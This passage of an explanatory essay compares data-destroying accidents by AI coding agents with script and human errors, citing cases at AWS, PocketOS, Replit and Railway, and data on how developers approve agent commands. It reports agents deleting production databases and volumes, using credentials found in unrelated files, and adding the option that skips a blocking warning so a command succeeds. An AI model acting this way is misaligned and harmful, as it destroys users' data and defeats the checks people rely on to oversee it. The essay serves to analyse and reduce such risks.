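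Amazon's reply is correct about what could have happened. The role allowed the deletion, so a script or an engineer with that role could have done the same. This is the worst-case claim applied to a cloud account. Gizmodo objects that a person could have made the error but an agent did make it. That doesn't settle the question either, because one accident can't show whether agents have more accidents than people do.

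Amazon's more useful claim to the newspaper was that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. If true, this would support the added-risk claim. Testing it would require separate accident rates per thousand production changes for agents and people, which Amazon's reply doesn't give. Neither side is neutral, since Amazon sells Kiro and the newspaper's sources were unnamed employees, some of them skeptical of the tools.

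They also disagree about how many accidents there were. Employees described an earlier disruption that involved Amazon Q. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", though it had told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. The dispute may be partly about what counts as affecting AWS.

Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for production access. This protects against mistakes by engineers as well as agents, which fits the company's view of the cause.

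### Why one fix is not enough

Removing one space from Bumblebee's script protected everyone who downloaded it afterward. The command that deleted Grigorev's database has no similar fix, because the command was valid and was wrong only for the folder and state file it was run with that evening. Crane's agent wrote a request to delete one particular volume, so correcting that request would not protect any other Railway customer.

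Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands a year for a developer, and one command in a million destroys something valuable. The chance of such an accident is about 1 percent a year, and it stays the same the next year unless the model or the environment it runs in changes. If a script started with the same 1 percent risk, that risk would fall to almost zero by the next year, provided somebody reported the fault and the developer installed the fix.

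The contrast is less sharp than this example suggests, because agents' accidents resemble one another. Mixing up live and test systems played a part at Replit and PocketOS. In July 2026, the Russian news site SecurityLab reported the same mistake by a newer model, Claude Opus 5, and backups saved only part of the data. One change to the systems agents use can therefore prevent many accidents. Railway now keeps volumes recoverable for 48 hours after any program deletes them, and *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) presents this as protection against "a runaway script or an overeager agent". Scripts can also fail in ways that are hard to pin down, as Valve found.

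Agents can also make the same old errors as scripts. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's headline, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, gives the cause. Junctions look like folders but lead to other folders, and a careless script can also follow them and delete the files there.

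An agent's freedom to choose its own steps has no counterpart in a script. Bumblebee's installer deleted the wrong folder, but it was always going to delete a folder. A makefile doesn't meet a failed login and conclude that deleting a disk would help. Abdelwahab makes a similar point: a person who types a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift. (Railway had reason to stress this, since its own system had carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation.)

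The same freedom weakens warnings written for people. Prisma, which makes database tools, explains that when a warning blocks an unattended command, the error text often includes the option that skips it. An agent trying to get the command to succeed may add that option. Prisma says this is how a request to change one field in a database's design ended with 87 deleted tables. The project's settings pointed to the production database, and the tool didn't check for this. A script can use the same option, but only if its author included it beforehand.

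Credentials also matter, and some developers hand them over knowingly. One programmer Willison quotes gave an agent access to his live Google Cloud systems, and it promptly wiped a database password and locked his network. Crane did not knowingly give his agent the token. Any program running with his user rights could have read it, so a malicious makefile could have deleted the same volume, and the worst-case claim still holds. But an ordinary makefile, even a badly written one, does not search unrelated files for a token, so accidental use of one is much more likely with an agent.

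Railway's documentation describes a direct response to this: one of its file-deletion commands now refuses to run when an AI agent calls it.

### What people let through

An approval prompt could have stopped some of these accidents if the developer had turned it on and read it. UpGuard collected public Claude Code settings files and counted the commands that developers had allowed the agent to run without asking.

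| Command allowed with any arguments | Share of files |
|---|---|
| find, which searches for files and can run other commands on them | 29.0% |
| rm, which deletes files | 22.2% |
| curl, which sends requests to websites and online services | 21.3% |
| Python, which can run any program written in that language | 14.5% |

Only 1.1 percent of the files had a rule forbidding anything. The share that pre-approved rm, 22.2 percent (4,101 files), probably understates how many developers had pre-approved deletion, because find and Python can delete files as well. The PocketOS agent deleted its volume with curl, so a rule about rm would not have stopped it. But developers normally keep this settings file out of their public projects, so those who published theirs may be less careful than most.

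Developers who do see the prompts rarely refuse. Claude Code users approved 93 percent of prompts according to a figure relayed by Resilient Cyber, and more recently 97 percent according to Anthropic. Most commands are harmless, so those figures don't prove carelessness. The test described earlier, in which 13.6 percent of participants refused a plainly dangerous command, is better evidence. According to Hyrax's summary, people blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands.

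In the example of one destructive command in a million, a person who refuses 5 percent of such commands lowers the yearly chance of an accident from 1 percent to about 0.95 percent, while a check that stops 89 percent lowers it to about 0.1 percent. Real accidents may be harder to stop, because the test used obviously dangerous commands. Grigorev watched Claude propose the destructive step and found it sensible, and an automatic check might have allowed it too. On the other hand, the participants were paid testers, presumably with nothing of their own to lose, so developers at work may pay more attention.

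People do pay attention to some approval requests. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans, the outlines an agent proposes before it starts work. A plan is easier to judge than a command that comes after dozens of others, but it can't include a deletion that the agent decides on later.

Bumblebee and Steam deleted users' files with no agent involved. The data at PocketOS and Replit would almost certainly have survived without an agent, since neither Crane nor Lemkin wanted anything deleted. Grigorev might have wiped his platform by hand, but only by replacing the state file himself and then choosing to destroy everything it listed. An AWS engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment as Kiro did, but it isn't clear from the public accounts whether one would have.
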